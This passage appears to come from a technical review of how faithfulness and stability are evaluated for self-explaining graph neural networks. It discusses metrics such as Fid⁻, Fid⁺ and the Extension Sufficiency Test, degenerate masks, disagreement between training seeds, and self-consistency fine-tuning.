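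However, co-training also ties the total amount of highlighting to the answer, regardless of which atoms are highlighted. A network could in principle meet the co-training target by giving high scores to irrelevant atoms. It is unknown whether MEGAN's full loss permits such masks at its minimum, or whether training ever produces them. Fidelity* can't settle this, because switching off a channel would also remove the information about the answer carried by the total amount of highlighting. The prediction could therefore move in the expected direction even if the highlighted atoms were irrelevant.

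### What the metrics change

Faithfulness metrics differ mainly in how they alter the graph or the mask.

| Metric | Alteration | Expected result for a faithful mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ | Deletes everything outside the highlighted part | Same prediction |
| Robust Fid⁻ | Deletes random edges outside it | Same prediction |
| Unfaithfulness | Sets the features outside it to 0 | Same prediction |
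| Suf | Swaps in the remainder of another graph | Same prediction |
| Fid⁺ | Deletes the highlighted part | Different prediction |
| Robust Fid⁺ | Deletes random edges inside it | Different prediction |
| Nec | Deletes a fixed number of edges inside it | Different prediction |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Replaces the scores with random ones | Different prediction |

Papers do not use the terms "sufficiency" and "necessity" consistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid⁺, which most papers treat as a measure of necessity. Christiansen and colleagues found better scores on Fid⁻ than on Fid⁺ and concluded that the networks were better at producing necessary explanations, which reverses their own definitions.

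A degenerate mask can pass the Fid⁻ test. For example, in a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, the red nodes outnumber the blue ones, so the extractor highlights the green node and the network predicts 0. Fid⁻ then deletes everything except the green node and reruns the whole network, including the extractor.

| Graph given to the network | Red | Blue | Highlighted node | Prediction |
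|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 3 | 2 | Green | 0 |
| Green node alone | 0 | 0 | Green | 0 |
| Whole graph without its edges | 3 | 2 | Green | 0 |
| Everything except the green node | 3 | 2 | None available | Undecided |
| Green, violet and one blue node | 0 | 1 | Violet | 1 |

With no red or blue nodes left, the counts tie at 0, and the extractor's rule assigns ties to green. The prediction doesn't change, so Fid⁻ classifies the green node as sufficient. Metrics that delete only edges also fail to detect the problem, because the numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same.

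Fid⁺ deletes the green node, which leaves the predictor without its code. The prediction becomes undecided, so Fid⁺ counts the node as necessary. Requiring a mask to pass both tests therefore doesn't help. Necessity metrics in general have this weakness here, because the predictor does depend on the highlighted node, even though the node played no part in how the network determined the label.

For graphs with a blue majority, Fid⁻ does expose the code. Keeping only the violet node also gives a tie, but the extractor then searches for a green node, which has been removed. Which label escapes detection depends only on how the extractor handles ties.

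### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table exposes the failure. The green node is still present, but the prediction has changed from 0 to 1, so it must depend on something outside the mask. Azzolin and colleagues built a metric on this idea, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all graphs G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here R is the highlighted part and d measures the distance between two predictions. EST covers every graph between the highlighted part alone and the whole graph, and it takes the largest change in prediction instead of the average. A change that appears in only a few graphs therefore counts even if most alterations have no effect.

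In the example, the six nodes other than green can each be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. Six combinations contain the violet node and more blue nodes than red ones, and each changes the prediction to 1. If the mask instead highlights all three red nodes, no combination can change the prediction, since at most two blue nodes are available.

Checking every combination is impossible for larger graphs, so the practical version checks a random sample of them. Each sample includes the whole highlighted part. It keeps each other node with probability 0.5, then keeps each remaining edge outside the highlighted part with probability 0.5. For the graph with three red and two blue nodes, 50 samples would miss the problem less than 1% of the time.

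### Testing the tests

Someone who controls a network's training can also deliberately produce degenerate masks. Azzolin and colleagues used such masks to compare the metrics, since a good metric should reject all of them. The table shows the share of GSAT's masks that each metric rejected, with at most 50 alterations per graph. Each example in the sentiment data is a sentence with a comma and a full stop added as isolated nodes.

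| Metric | RBGV | MNIST | MUTAG | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Robust Fid⁻ | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Suf | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Fid⁺ | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 50% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

EST is the most reliable metric overall, but it misses half the masks on RBGV. Every other metric falls to 50% or less on at least one dataset.

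A metric could get high rejection rates by rejecting nearly every mask, so the researchers also tested masks that contained all the relevant information. These masks highlighted every node of the majority colour on RBGV, and the digit and the patches around it on MNIST. In this test, EST rejected 1% of GSAT's masks on RBGV and 5% on MNIST, while Suf rejected 78% and 35%.

Azzolin and colleagues treat Suf's rejections as errors, but on RBGV some of them are justified. Suppose a mask highlights three red nodes, and Suf combines them with the four blue nodes left over from a graph with five red and four blue nodes. The resulting graph has three red and four blue nodes, so its correct label is 1. The three red nodes are therefore sufficient only if no blue nodes are added. EST never adds anything to a graph, so it can't detect this kind of dependence.

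### Masks after ordinary training

Degenerate masks can also arise unintentionally. Azzolin and colleagues trained three networks with their usual losses, using settings that encouraged sparse masks. They also reduced the share of the graph that DIR keeps to 1% on RBGV and 10% on the sentiment data. The last column describes masks from individual training runs.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid⁻ | Highlighted part |
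|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% | One red or one blue node |
| | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | The violet node or one blue node |
| MNIST | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit and some background |
| | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% | Scattered atoms |
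| | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% | Scattered atoms |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | Emotional words |
| | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | Punctuation and common words |

The contrast is clearest on MNIST, where SMGNN recognises most digits but its masks highlight the background. Their explanation AUC is 0.43, compared with 0.83 for GSAT. Blank space can help to identify a digit, so a background mask isn't necessarily degenerate. But EST rejects 99.5% of these masks, which means that removing some of the patches outside the mask nearly always changes the prediction. Removing patches is not enough by itself to change SMGNN's predictions, because EST rejected only about 1% of its masks in the test with masks that covered the digit.

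The size of the gap between SMGNN and GSAT depends partly on how the researchers used the scores to decide which nodes were highlighted. For GSAT on MNIST, they highlighted nodes with scores above 0.9. For SMGNN, they first rescaled each graph's scores to run from 0 to 1, then highlighted nodes above 0.5. GSAT's masks also cover some background, and a larger mask leaves EST less to remove.

On RBGV, one SMGNN run highlighted both the green and violet nodes for label 0 and nothing for label 1, so the label was encoded in whether the mask was empty. The first theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a non-empty mask, but the result misleads a reader in the same way.

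The theorem doesn't cover DIR either, because DIR fixes the share of the graph to keep. Yet in one run on the sentiment data, it highlighted the comma and full stop for negative sentences and often chose words such as "and" or "by" for positive ones. Accuracy was only about two points lower than with the usual share of 60%. A size limit that is too strict for the task may encourage this, because the mask can't include all the evidence but can still encode the label.

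GSAT's zero rejection rate on the sentiment data is uninformative, because nearly all the scores were close to 1 and the mask covered the whole sentence. This means there is no graph between the highlighted part and the whole, so EST is 0 by definition. SMGNN's low rate on the same data is more encouraging. In a sentence about "the worst revenge-of-the-nerds clichés", one run highlighted "worst", "revenge" and "dredge".

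On MUTAG, one GSAT run gave almost every atom a score of about 0.84 and singled out only an occasional carbon or nitrogen. This doesn't directly contradict the explanation AUC of 0.996 that Miao and colleagues found for GSAT, because they scored edges instead of nodes, used a different underlying network and computed the AUC only on mutagens. GSAT uses a shared encoder, which researchers had proposed to protect against degenerate explanations in text models, but it doesn't seem to be enough here.

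### The limits of EST

EST can reject a faithful mask when its altered graphs are unlike anything in the training data. For example, the model may make a strange prediction for a molecule with half its atoms missing. This could partly explain the high rejection rates on MUTAG. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk because they consider wrongly trusting a mask worse than wrongly rejecting it.

Researchers have tried to reduce this problem in other metrics. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, describe one method that retrains the model on altered graphs and others that randomise the alterations or fine-tune the model. Retraining includes altered graphs in the training data, but it also changes the model, so the result shows whether the highlighted part is informative rather than whether the original model used it.

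A limited sampling budget causes errors in the other direction, because a small sample can miss reversals. If a graph has 20 red and 10 blue nodes, only about 2% of random samples have a blue majority, and half of those lack the violet node needed to change the prediction to 1. Fifty samples would find a clear reversal only about 42% of the time. In the tests on deliberately degenerate masks, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV rose steadily with the budget, from about 50% to 65%. Random sampling also produces duplicates, so a search aimed at likely reversals might work better.

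EST also does not detect redundancy, where a mask highlights irrelevant parts alongside relevant ones. Adding a node to the mask can only shrink the set of graphs that EST considers, so it cannot worsen the exact score. A low EST score is therefore informative only if the mask is small.

A high EST score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. On RBGV, EST can reject both GSAT's single red node, which is related to the task, and the green node, which is not. For a majority vote, EST penalises any mask that omits enough of the majority colour to change the result.

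### Comparison with random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues found in 2023 that the masks of self-explaining networks were often no more faithful than random ones. They tested GISST and the prototype-based networks ProtGNN and PIGNN, with five runs on each of four datasets. These included BBBP, where molecules are labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain, and BAMultiShapes, where a graph's label depends on whether it contains exactly two of three possible motifs. Results were mixed, and those for GISST are typical.

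| Dataset | Fid⁻, mask | Fid⁻, random | Fid⁺, mask | Fid⁺, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

A lower Fid⁻ and a higher Fid⁺ are better. GISST's masks beat random subgraphs on both measures for MUTAG and BAMultiShapes and on neither for BBBP. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 0.25.

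The most striking failure came from a version of PIGNN that classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly. Deleting the part it highlighted affected only 1% of predictions, while deleting a random part of the same size affected 50%. Used alone, the highlighted part also did worse than a random one (Fid⁻ of 0.59 versus 0.50).

A good absolute score can be equally misleading. ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on MUTAG, but so did random subgraphs, presumably because the model's output hardly changed no matter which subgraph it received.

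Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations from prototype-based networks may be faithful to the comparison with prototypes but lose accuracy when converted into subgraphs. That can't explain the results for GISST, which scores edges directly. The study was preliminary and tested only one mask-based network, so it provides little evidence about GSAT or MEGAN.

### Metrics that disagree

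In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved that two sufficiency metrics that alter the graph in different ways can disagree by as much as their scale allows, depending on the model and the graph. The same is true of two necessity metrics. Readers therefore can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which alterations were used. A company that chose the alterations without disclosing them could make its explanations look better than they are.

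They also compared GSAT with LECI, a network designed to ignore features that vary between data sources. On a synthetic motif dataset, LECI's masks scored higher for sufficiency when the metric swapped remainders and deleted edges (81 to 78 out of 100), but GSAT's scored higher when the metric only deleted edges (84 to 82). These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

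Common necessity metrics don't penalise irrelevant edges in a mask. For example, if a network with one round of message passing labels the first node in a line of nodes, only the edge from the second node to the first can affect the label. Fid⁺ deletes everything the mask highlights, so it gives the same score to a mask that highlights only that edge and to one that highlights the entire line. Robust Fid⁺ deletes each highlighted edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of deleting the important edge is also the same for both masks.

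Nec fixes this by deleting the same number of highlighted edges from every graph, based on the average graph size in the dataset. A larger mask therefore lowers the chance of deleting the important edge. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's masks from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Nec fell from 54 to 34. Robust Fid⁺ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, although the masks were much less selective.

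Di Mauro and colleagues point out that "deleting an edge" can mean two things. One is to remove the edge from the graph and recompute everything that depends on it, such as attention weights. The other is to keep the graph unchanged and block only the message on that edge. Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3, which gives 4. Removing the first two edges gives an average of 3. Blocking the first two messages gives 1, because the remaining message keeps its weight of one third.

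The two procedures give identical results for GIN, which adds up unweighted messages. They can differ for graph convolutional networks, whose weights depend on the number of neighbours, and for attention networks such as GATv2. To measure the difference, Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank edges once based on each procedure, then scored both rankings under both procedures.

For GIN, the results agreed on all nine datasets. For graph convolutional networks and GATv2, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the procedure in 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that could be evaluated. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the procedure used to build it.

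These were post-hoc rankings, but the same question arises for self-explaining networks. An edge mask usually weakens messages, while Fid⁻ and EST remove nodes and edges from the graph. Unless the predictor works like GIN, these tests may change the computation in ways that the mask doesn't.

### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

Maximising faithfulness isn't always sensible, even with a good metric. Azzolin and colleagues define an explanation as strictly faithful if no change outside the highlighted part affects the output and every change inside it does. They then consider injective networks, which give different internal representations to graphs that differ within the range their layers cover. GIN was designed to have this property as far as message passing allows.

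In an injective graph classifier, every node and edge has some effect on the output, so the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. When the network labels a single node, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within L steps of that node, where L is the number of message-passing rounds. These explanations don't depend on the trained weights, so they don't show what the network has learned. A useful explanation of such a network has to ignore small effects, which requires choosing a threshold.

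Self-explaining networks can avoid this result because their extractor can remove parts of the graph before the predictor receives it. In practice, information often leaks back in. The 2025 study identifies four design features that help to prevent this:

- The predictor starts from the original node features, since the extractor's vectors already contain information from other nodes.
- Irrelevant parts get a score of exactly 0.
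- The readout also applies the mask.
- Nodes receive messages only from their neighbours, without a shortcut across the whole graph.

GSAT lacks exact zeros and a masked readout. Adding the masked readout raised its faithfulness from 60 to 65 on one synthetic dataset and from 27 to 33 on BBBP, on a 0-to-100 scale that combines sufficiency and necessity. Accuracy changed little. Across the networks and datasets where a small explanation made sense, a masked readout improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons. These gains support the earlier argument that an unmasked readout lets hidden information through, but they are modest.

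Exact zeros had much less predictable effects. They raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another self-explaining network, from 33 to 46 on both BBBP and BAMultiShapes. For GSAT on a synthetic motif dataset, they cut accuracy from 92% to 53% and faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because dropped edges provide almost no training signal.

On sentiment data, most of these changes lowered faithfulness. The masks tended to give nearly equal scores to the whole graph, and an ordinary GIN was about as accurate as the specialised networks. If the evidence is spread throughout a sentence, a network forced to rely on a few words may lose information it needs.

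None of the first three features would prevent the colour code. The predictor in that example already ignores everything except the green or violet node, and the hidden step takes place in the extractor. Restricting messages to neighbours would stop the extractor from using isolated nodes as a code, but not nodes close to the evidence. Azzolin and colleagues therefore suggest also making the extractor more stable, so that its mask doesn't change when irrelevant parts of the graph do.

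## Whether a mask is stable across seeds and repeated passes

Checking whether a mask is stable doesn't require a known correct explanation. One check is to retrain the same network from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights and the random choices made during training, and compare the masks. Another is to give a trained network its own highlighted subgraph as input and see whether it highlights the same edges again. Self-explaining networks often fail both checks, probably because in both cases edges that the prediction doesn't need can end up with almost any score.

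### Different seeds, different masks

In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), Tai, Zhong and colleagues compared self-explaining networks trained on the same data with different seeds and found that their masks were inconsistent. They measured this with structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the edges that one explanation includes and another leaves out. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) had used SHD for post-hoc explainers, whose explanations also vary between runs. On Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset, the SHD between the top six edges of different runs averaged 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer.

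Suppose three training runs give the following scores for 2-nitropropane, and a bond counts as highlighted if its score is above 0.5.

| Bond | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N=O | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| N–O | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| C–N | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| C–C (each) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

Run 1 highlights only the nitro group, run 2 adds both C–C bonds, and run 3 adds the C–N bond. The pairwise distances are 2, 1 and 3, so the average SHD is 2. Yet every run ranks the two nitro bonds first and has a perfect explanation AUC.

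Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, report these distances between runs. (Benzene is a set of molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring.)

| Network | BA-2Motifs | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | 10.44 | 16.06 | 12.65 |
| GSAT | 4.58 | 6.93 | 10.08 |

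SHD depends on the size of the graphs and on how many edges count as highlighted, so the values are comparable only within a column. SMGNN's masks on BA-2Motifs differ by more than ten edges, although their explanation AUC is 0.993. The masks rank the motif's edges almost perfectly, so most of the differences are probably in the rest of the graph.

### Why irrelevant edges get high scores

Tai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy, meaning high scores on edges that add nothing to the explanation, which they trace to weak pressure for conciseness. The size and information penalties used in training act roughly like a budget for the total score. Suppose a graph has 25 edges, six of them in the motif, and the budget is 12 points. Giving each motif edge a score of 1 uses six points. The other six can go to any of the 19 irrelevant edges. If the predictor ignores those edges,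 the loss is the same whichever ones receive the points, so the random seed determines which ones score high.

A stronger penalty is the obvious remedy, but its strength is hard to set. Graphs differ in how much relevant structure they contain, so a budget that suits a molecule with three nitro groups is too large for a molecule with one. Researchers also tend to choose the penalty's weight by validation accuracy, which drops when relevant edges are removed but may not change when superfluous ones are kept. Tai and colleagues identify both problems in their paper on repeated passes. Overcorrecting can also lower accuracy, which fell to 81% for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs.

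Redundancy can't depend on mask size alone, however. GSAT's average score is higher than SMGNN's on both Benzene (0.57 against 0.47) and the mutagenicity data (0.44 against about 0.2), yet its runs agree more closely on both, possibly because its penalty pulls every unneeded edge towards the same default score. A weak size penalty may leave such edges with whatever scores training happened to give them.

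Disagreement between runs also doesn't prove that any mask is unfaithful. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the label, two networks may rely on different groups. Each mask could then be faithful to its own network. Explanation flipping in MEGAN is a more serious kind of seed dependence, because the stated meaning of the same evidence changes when the channels swap roles.

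### Averaging masks over several models

As a remedy, Tai and colleagues propose an explanation ensemble, in which they train several networks from different seeds and average their scores for each edge. In the 2-nitropropane example, the average highlights only the nitro group, because the two nitro bonds score high in every run while each of the other bonds scores high in at most one.

Averaging cut SMGNN's SHD to 4.99 on BA-2Motifs, 8.55 on Benzene and 6.21 on the mutagenicity data, or about half the original values. If errors in different runs were independent, the reduction would be similar, since averaging five independent errors shrinks their typical size to 1/√5, or 45%. This comparison is rough because SHD counts edges and doesn't measure the size of errors. The explanation AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.91 on Benzene and from 0.993 to 0.996 on BA-2Motifs, where it had little room to improve.

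An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation as a single model. The averaged mask also doesn't belong to any one of the five networks, so one can't test its faithfulness by checking whether a particular network keeps its prediction. Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share, either. In *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhou and colleagues address the first two problems by training a single model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus. This restores a single mask and a single prediction, and moves the extra computation from prediction to training.

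### Feeding a network its own mask

Even a single trained network can give two different masks for what should be the same evidence. Let M₁ be the scores for a graph G, and let M₂ be the scores when the same network receives G with its edges weighted by M₁. A common measure of self-inconsistency is the mean absolute difference over the edges:

D = (1/|E|) Σ |M₁(e) − M₂(e)|

Here |E| is the number of edges. If D is 0, the highlighted subgraph produces the same mask again, so the network is self-consistent on this graph.

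The second mask can differ from the first because the extractor computes scores from node vectors, and the first mask weakens the messages that form those vectors. One round of message passing on 2-nitropropane gave the nitrogen the vector (1, 1, 2), which counts one carbon, the nitrogen itself and two oxygens. With the scores from the opening example (0.9 for N=O, 0.7 for C–N, 0.5 for N–O and 0.2 for each C–C bond), the second pass gives it (0.7, 1, 1.4). The central carbon changes more, from (3, 1, 0) to (1.4, 0.7, 0), because its C–C bonds now carry only a fifth of their messages. The small network that scores the C–C bonds therefore receives quite different inputs on the second pass, although its weights are the same.

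Edge scores change between passes mainly on irrelevant edges. Tai and colleagues plotted first-pass scores against second-pass scores for GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT on BA-2Motifs. The motif's edges stayed close to the diagonal, and the visible deviations came mostly from a subset of the other edges. Tai and colleagues found the same contrast in SMGNN and GSAT on four datasets.

### Edges with a signal of their own

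Masking disturbs messages throughout the graph, so it doesn't by itself explain why only some scores change. The 2026 paper on repeated passes proposes the hypothesis that edges fall into three groups. Positive-signal edges have a stable feature that the extractor has learned to score high, and negative-signal edges have one it has learned to score low. The scores of the remaining edges, which are context-driven, depend mostly on the messages arriving from around them. Relevant edges should belong to the first group, while irrelevant ones can belong to any of the three.

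In 2-nitropropane, the N=O bond's score could be stable because the bond joins a nitrogen and an oxygen. An atom's own features aren't multiplied by any edge score, so the first mask doesn't change them. A C–C bond, however, might score highly only because its central carbon received a message from the nitrogen. That message shrinks to 0.7 of its strength in the second pass, so the bond's score may drop.

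To test the hypothesis, Tai and colleagues correlated each edge's change in score with the average change among its neighbouring edges, using SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. Under weak penalties, the correlation was moderate for irrelevant edges and lower for relevant ones. As the penalty grew, the scores of relevant edges also began to change with those of their neighbours. At the strongest setting, where accuracy fell to 81%, the correlation for relevant edges could exceed that for irrelevant ones. Tai and colleagues conclude that too strong a penalty removes the stable signal from relevant edges too.

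The correlations fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from how edges behave and can't identify them in the network's weights. BA-2Motifs is also an awkward test case because all its nodes have the same features, so an edge's signal can't come from the features of the two nodes it connects, as it could in a molecule.

A simpler explanation may be enough for this dataset. A motif's edges mostly touch other edges of the motif, whose scores are near 1, so the first mask hardly changes the messages they receive. The sigmoid also dampens changes to high scores because it is flat near its ends. If the scoring network's raw output drops from 4 to 3, the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, whereas a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 takes it from 0.62 to 0.38. One could distinguish between these explanations by halving the weights around a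 relevant edge by hand and checking whether its own score holds.

The paper also derives a condition under which a mask stays within its budget with a chosen probability, but the condition is too loose to be very informative about real masks. For a probability of 80%, it reserves at least one full point for each context-driven edge, which is the most any edge can use.

### Fine-tuning for self-consistency

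If a good mask should reproduce itself, training can reward this directly. Tai and colleagues first train a self-explaining network in the usual way and then freeze its encoder. They continue to train the scoring network and the final classifier with an added loss:

L = L_original + η |M₁ − M₂|

L_original includes the prediction loss and any penalty on the mask, and η sets the weight of the new term. On BA-2Motifs, the difference between SMGNN's first and second masks fell from 16.9% to 1.8%.

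Although the new loss compares two masks from the same network, it also made masks from different networks more similar. The table gives the SHD between runs after fine-tuning, with and without averaging.

| Network | BA-2Motifs | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, fine-tuned | 3.48 | 7.19 | 2.51 |
| SMGNN, fine-tuned and averaged | 1.52 | 4.14 | 1.44 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.38 |
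| GSAT, fine-tuned and averaged | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

For SMGNN, fine-tuning reduced disagreement more than averaging did, and it needs only one model at prediction time. Self-consistency probably reduces disagreement by restricting the scores that an irrelevant edge can keep. For the second pass to reproduce a score of 0.5 to within 0.05, the scoring network's raw output must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. For a score of 1, any raw output above about 2.9 is enough. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore easier to reproduce than those in the middle. The prediction loss keeps the scores of relevant edges near 1, and those of irrelevant edges settle at a few stable levels.

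These levels depend on the original penalty. This group's implementation of GAT has no penalty, and fine-tuning it on the mutagenicity data produced an average score of 99.99%. The masks of different runs became practically identical, with an SHD of 0.04, and Fid⁻ was a perfect 0.00, but the explanation AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.82. A mask that keeps everything returns the original graph, so the second pass must give the same result. Adding a size penalty lowered the average score to about 10% and raised the AUC to 0.98.

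Some of the published gains may also come from the weight given to GSAT's information penalty. On BA-2Motifs, fine-tuning raised GSAT's explanation AUC from 0.984 to 0.993. In the later paper, Tai and colleagues got the same 0.993 without fine-tuning by lowering that weight from 1 to 0.05.

### Self-denoising

Self-denoising leaves the network as it is and corrects the finished mask. It treats a large change between passes as evidence against an edge and lowers the edge's first score accordingly:

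new score = max(0, (1 − η · |M₁ − M₂|) · M₁)

Here η is the strength of the correction. Suppose a relevant edge scores 0.70 and moves by 0.05 in the second pass, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.80 and moves by 0.40. With η = 1, the relevant edge gets 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and the irrelevant one 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, so the relevant edge now ranks higher. Any strength above about 0.35 would reverse their order.

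The formula penalizes a rise in an edge's score as much as an equal fall. A relevant edge that rises from 0.60 to 0.90 in the second pass ends up at 0.42, while an irrelevant edge that stays at 0.80 keeps its score. The method therefore depends on instability being concentrated in irrelevant edges, and too large an η also lowers the scores of slightly unstable relevant edges.

Tai and colleagues suggest 0.5 or 1 as reasonable defaults for the correction strength η. To choose it more carefully, they retrain only the classifier on the corrected masks for ten epochs and compare validation accuracies. The correction itself adds 4–6% to the computation. The increase is probably this small because the shared encoder has already processed the masked graph to make the prediction, so only the small scoring network has to run again.

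The following explanation AUCs are for networks based on GIN. The molecules in 3MR are labelled by whether they contain a three-membered ring.

| Dataset | SMGNN | + self-denoising | + fine-tuning | GSAT | + self-denoising | + fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 3MR | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Benzene | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
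| Mutagenicity | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

Self-denoising improved the AUC in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points for GAT on Benzene. Most gains outside Benzene are small because the masks already ranked the edges well. Each method does better in four of the eight comparisons in this table, although Tai and colleagues describe fine-tuning as often stronger. Self-denoising also improved the averaged masks, so self-denoising and averaging seem to correct partly different errors.

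With GraphSAGE and GatedGCN, two other graph networks, the results were similar but not uniform. GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs dipped slightly with both.

Accuracy hardly changed when the original classifier received the corrected masks. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy by up to 8 points, except for GSAT on BA-2Motifs, which was already at 100%. For CAL on BA-2Motifs, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.2% with the correction alone and to 99.8% with retraining, so most of the gain came from adapting the classifier.

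### Repeated passes on Spurious-Motif

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* feeds GSAT's mask back more than once and multiplies each new score by the previous one, so no score can rise. An edge that gets 0.8 and then 0.4 ends at 0.32, while one that gets 0.7 and then 0.65 ends at 0.455. Over several passes, scores for irrelevant edges fell quickly, and those for relevant edges mostly stayed high.

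With GIN, multiplying each new mask by the old one raised GSAT's explanation AUC on Spurious-Motif from 0.78 to 0.80 at b = 0.5 and from 0.72 to 0.80 at b = 0.9, without further training. Accuracy barely changed (52.7% to 53.4%, and 44.2% to 44.0%). The multiplication seems to be essential, because both measures stayed flat or gradually declined when each new mask replaced the old one.

Results on molecules were worse. On MolBACE, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme, the classification AUC fell from 73.8 to 68.3, and to 61.8 after fine-tuning with a consistency loss. The paper calls such losses small, which is hard to accept for a drop of 12 points. It also reports a jump from 77.6 to 96.9 on MolHIV, but this is probably due to a switch from AUC to accuracy. More than 96% of the molecules in MolHIV are inactive, so a model that always predicts "inactive" would reach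 about that accuracy.

This method's consistency loss imposes a different requirement from the one used by Tai and colleagues. Because the scores multiply, a mask stays the same from one pass to the next only if the second pass gives a score of 1 to every edge that still has any weight. Fine-tuning with this loss raised the explanation AUC at b = 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.84 with GIN. With PNA, however, fine-tuning with GSAT's original loss gave a higher AUC (0.87) than fine-tuning with the consistency loss (0.83).

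### Why a stable mask can still be unfaithful

Tai and colleagues justify fine-tuning by arguing that faithfulness implies self-consistency. They define a faithful mask as one that preserves the prediction when the network receives only the highlighted part. In the notation f(G) = g(e(G)), the implication actually runs the other way. If e(e(G)) = e(G), then

f(e(G)) = g(e(e(G))) = g(e(G)) = f(G)

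so a self-consistent network automatically keeps its prediction. The reverse doesn't hold. A network could highlight two nitro groups in the first pass and only one in the second, and still predict "mutagenic" both times.

On the mutagenicity data, fine-tuning reduced GSAT's Fid⁻, the rate of changed predictions, from 1.11% to 0.17%. This improvement is unsurprising, because Fid⁻ reruns the network on its own mask, and the new loss trains the network to withstand the same procedure. A low value shows that the fine-tuning worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the highlighted edges determined the original prediction.

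The colour-counting network that Azzolin and colleagues used to illustrate degenerate explanations can also pass the test. When its extractor receives only the green node, it finds no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie, and highlights the green node again. The mask is self-consistent even though the green node doesn't affect the count.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't rule out masks that encode the label without showing the evidence for it. Several networks could all learn to highlight a full stop in negative sentences and a comma in positive ones, and averaging their masks would preserve this code. Repeating the training or the explanation could not expose the code, but changing the evidence outside the mask, as the Extension Sufficiency Test does, could.

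## What a highlighted subgraph cannot express, and designs that add more

Suppose a faithful, stable mask on 2-nitropropane highlights the nitro group. A chemist still can't tell from it whether the network's prediction requires both oxygens or only one, or whether some other group could have cancelled the effect. The mask shows where the evidence is, but not the rule that turns the evidence into a label. For some labels the rule is obvious from the highlighted subgraph, but for others no subgraph conveys it.

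### Minimal explanations and prime implicants

Azzolin and colleagues made this precise in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They call a smallest subgraph that leads to the same label, which the usual losses favour in the ideal case described earlier, a minimal explanation. (The first version of the paper called it a trivial explanation.) They compare it with a stricter notion from logic, the prime implicant. For a network f, a graph G and a part R of that graph:

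- R is a minimal explanation if f(R) = f(G) and no smaller part of G gives the same prediction.
- R is a prime implicant explanation if f(R′) = f(G) for every R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G, and nothing can be removed from R without losing this guarantee.

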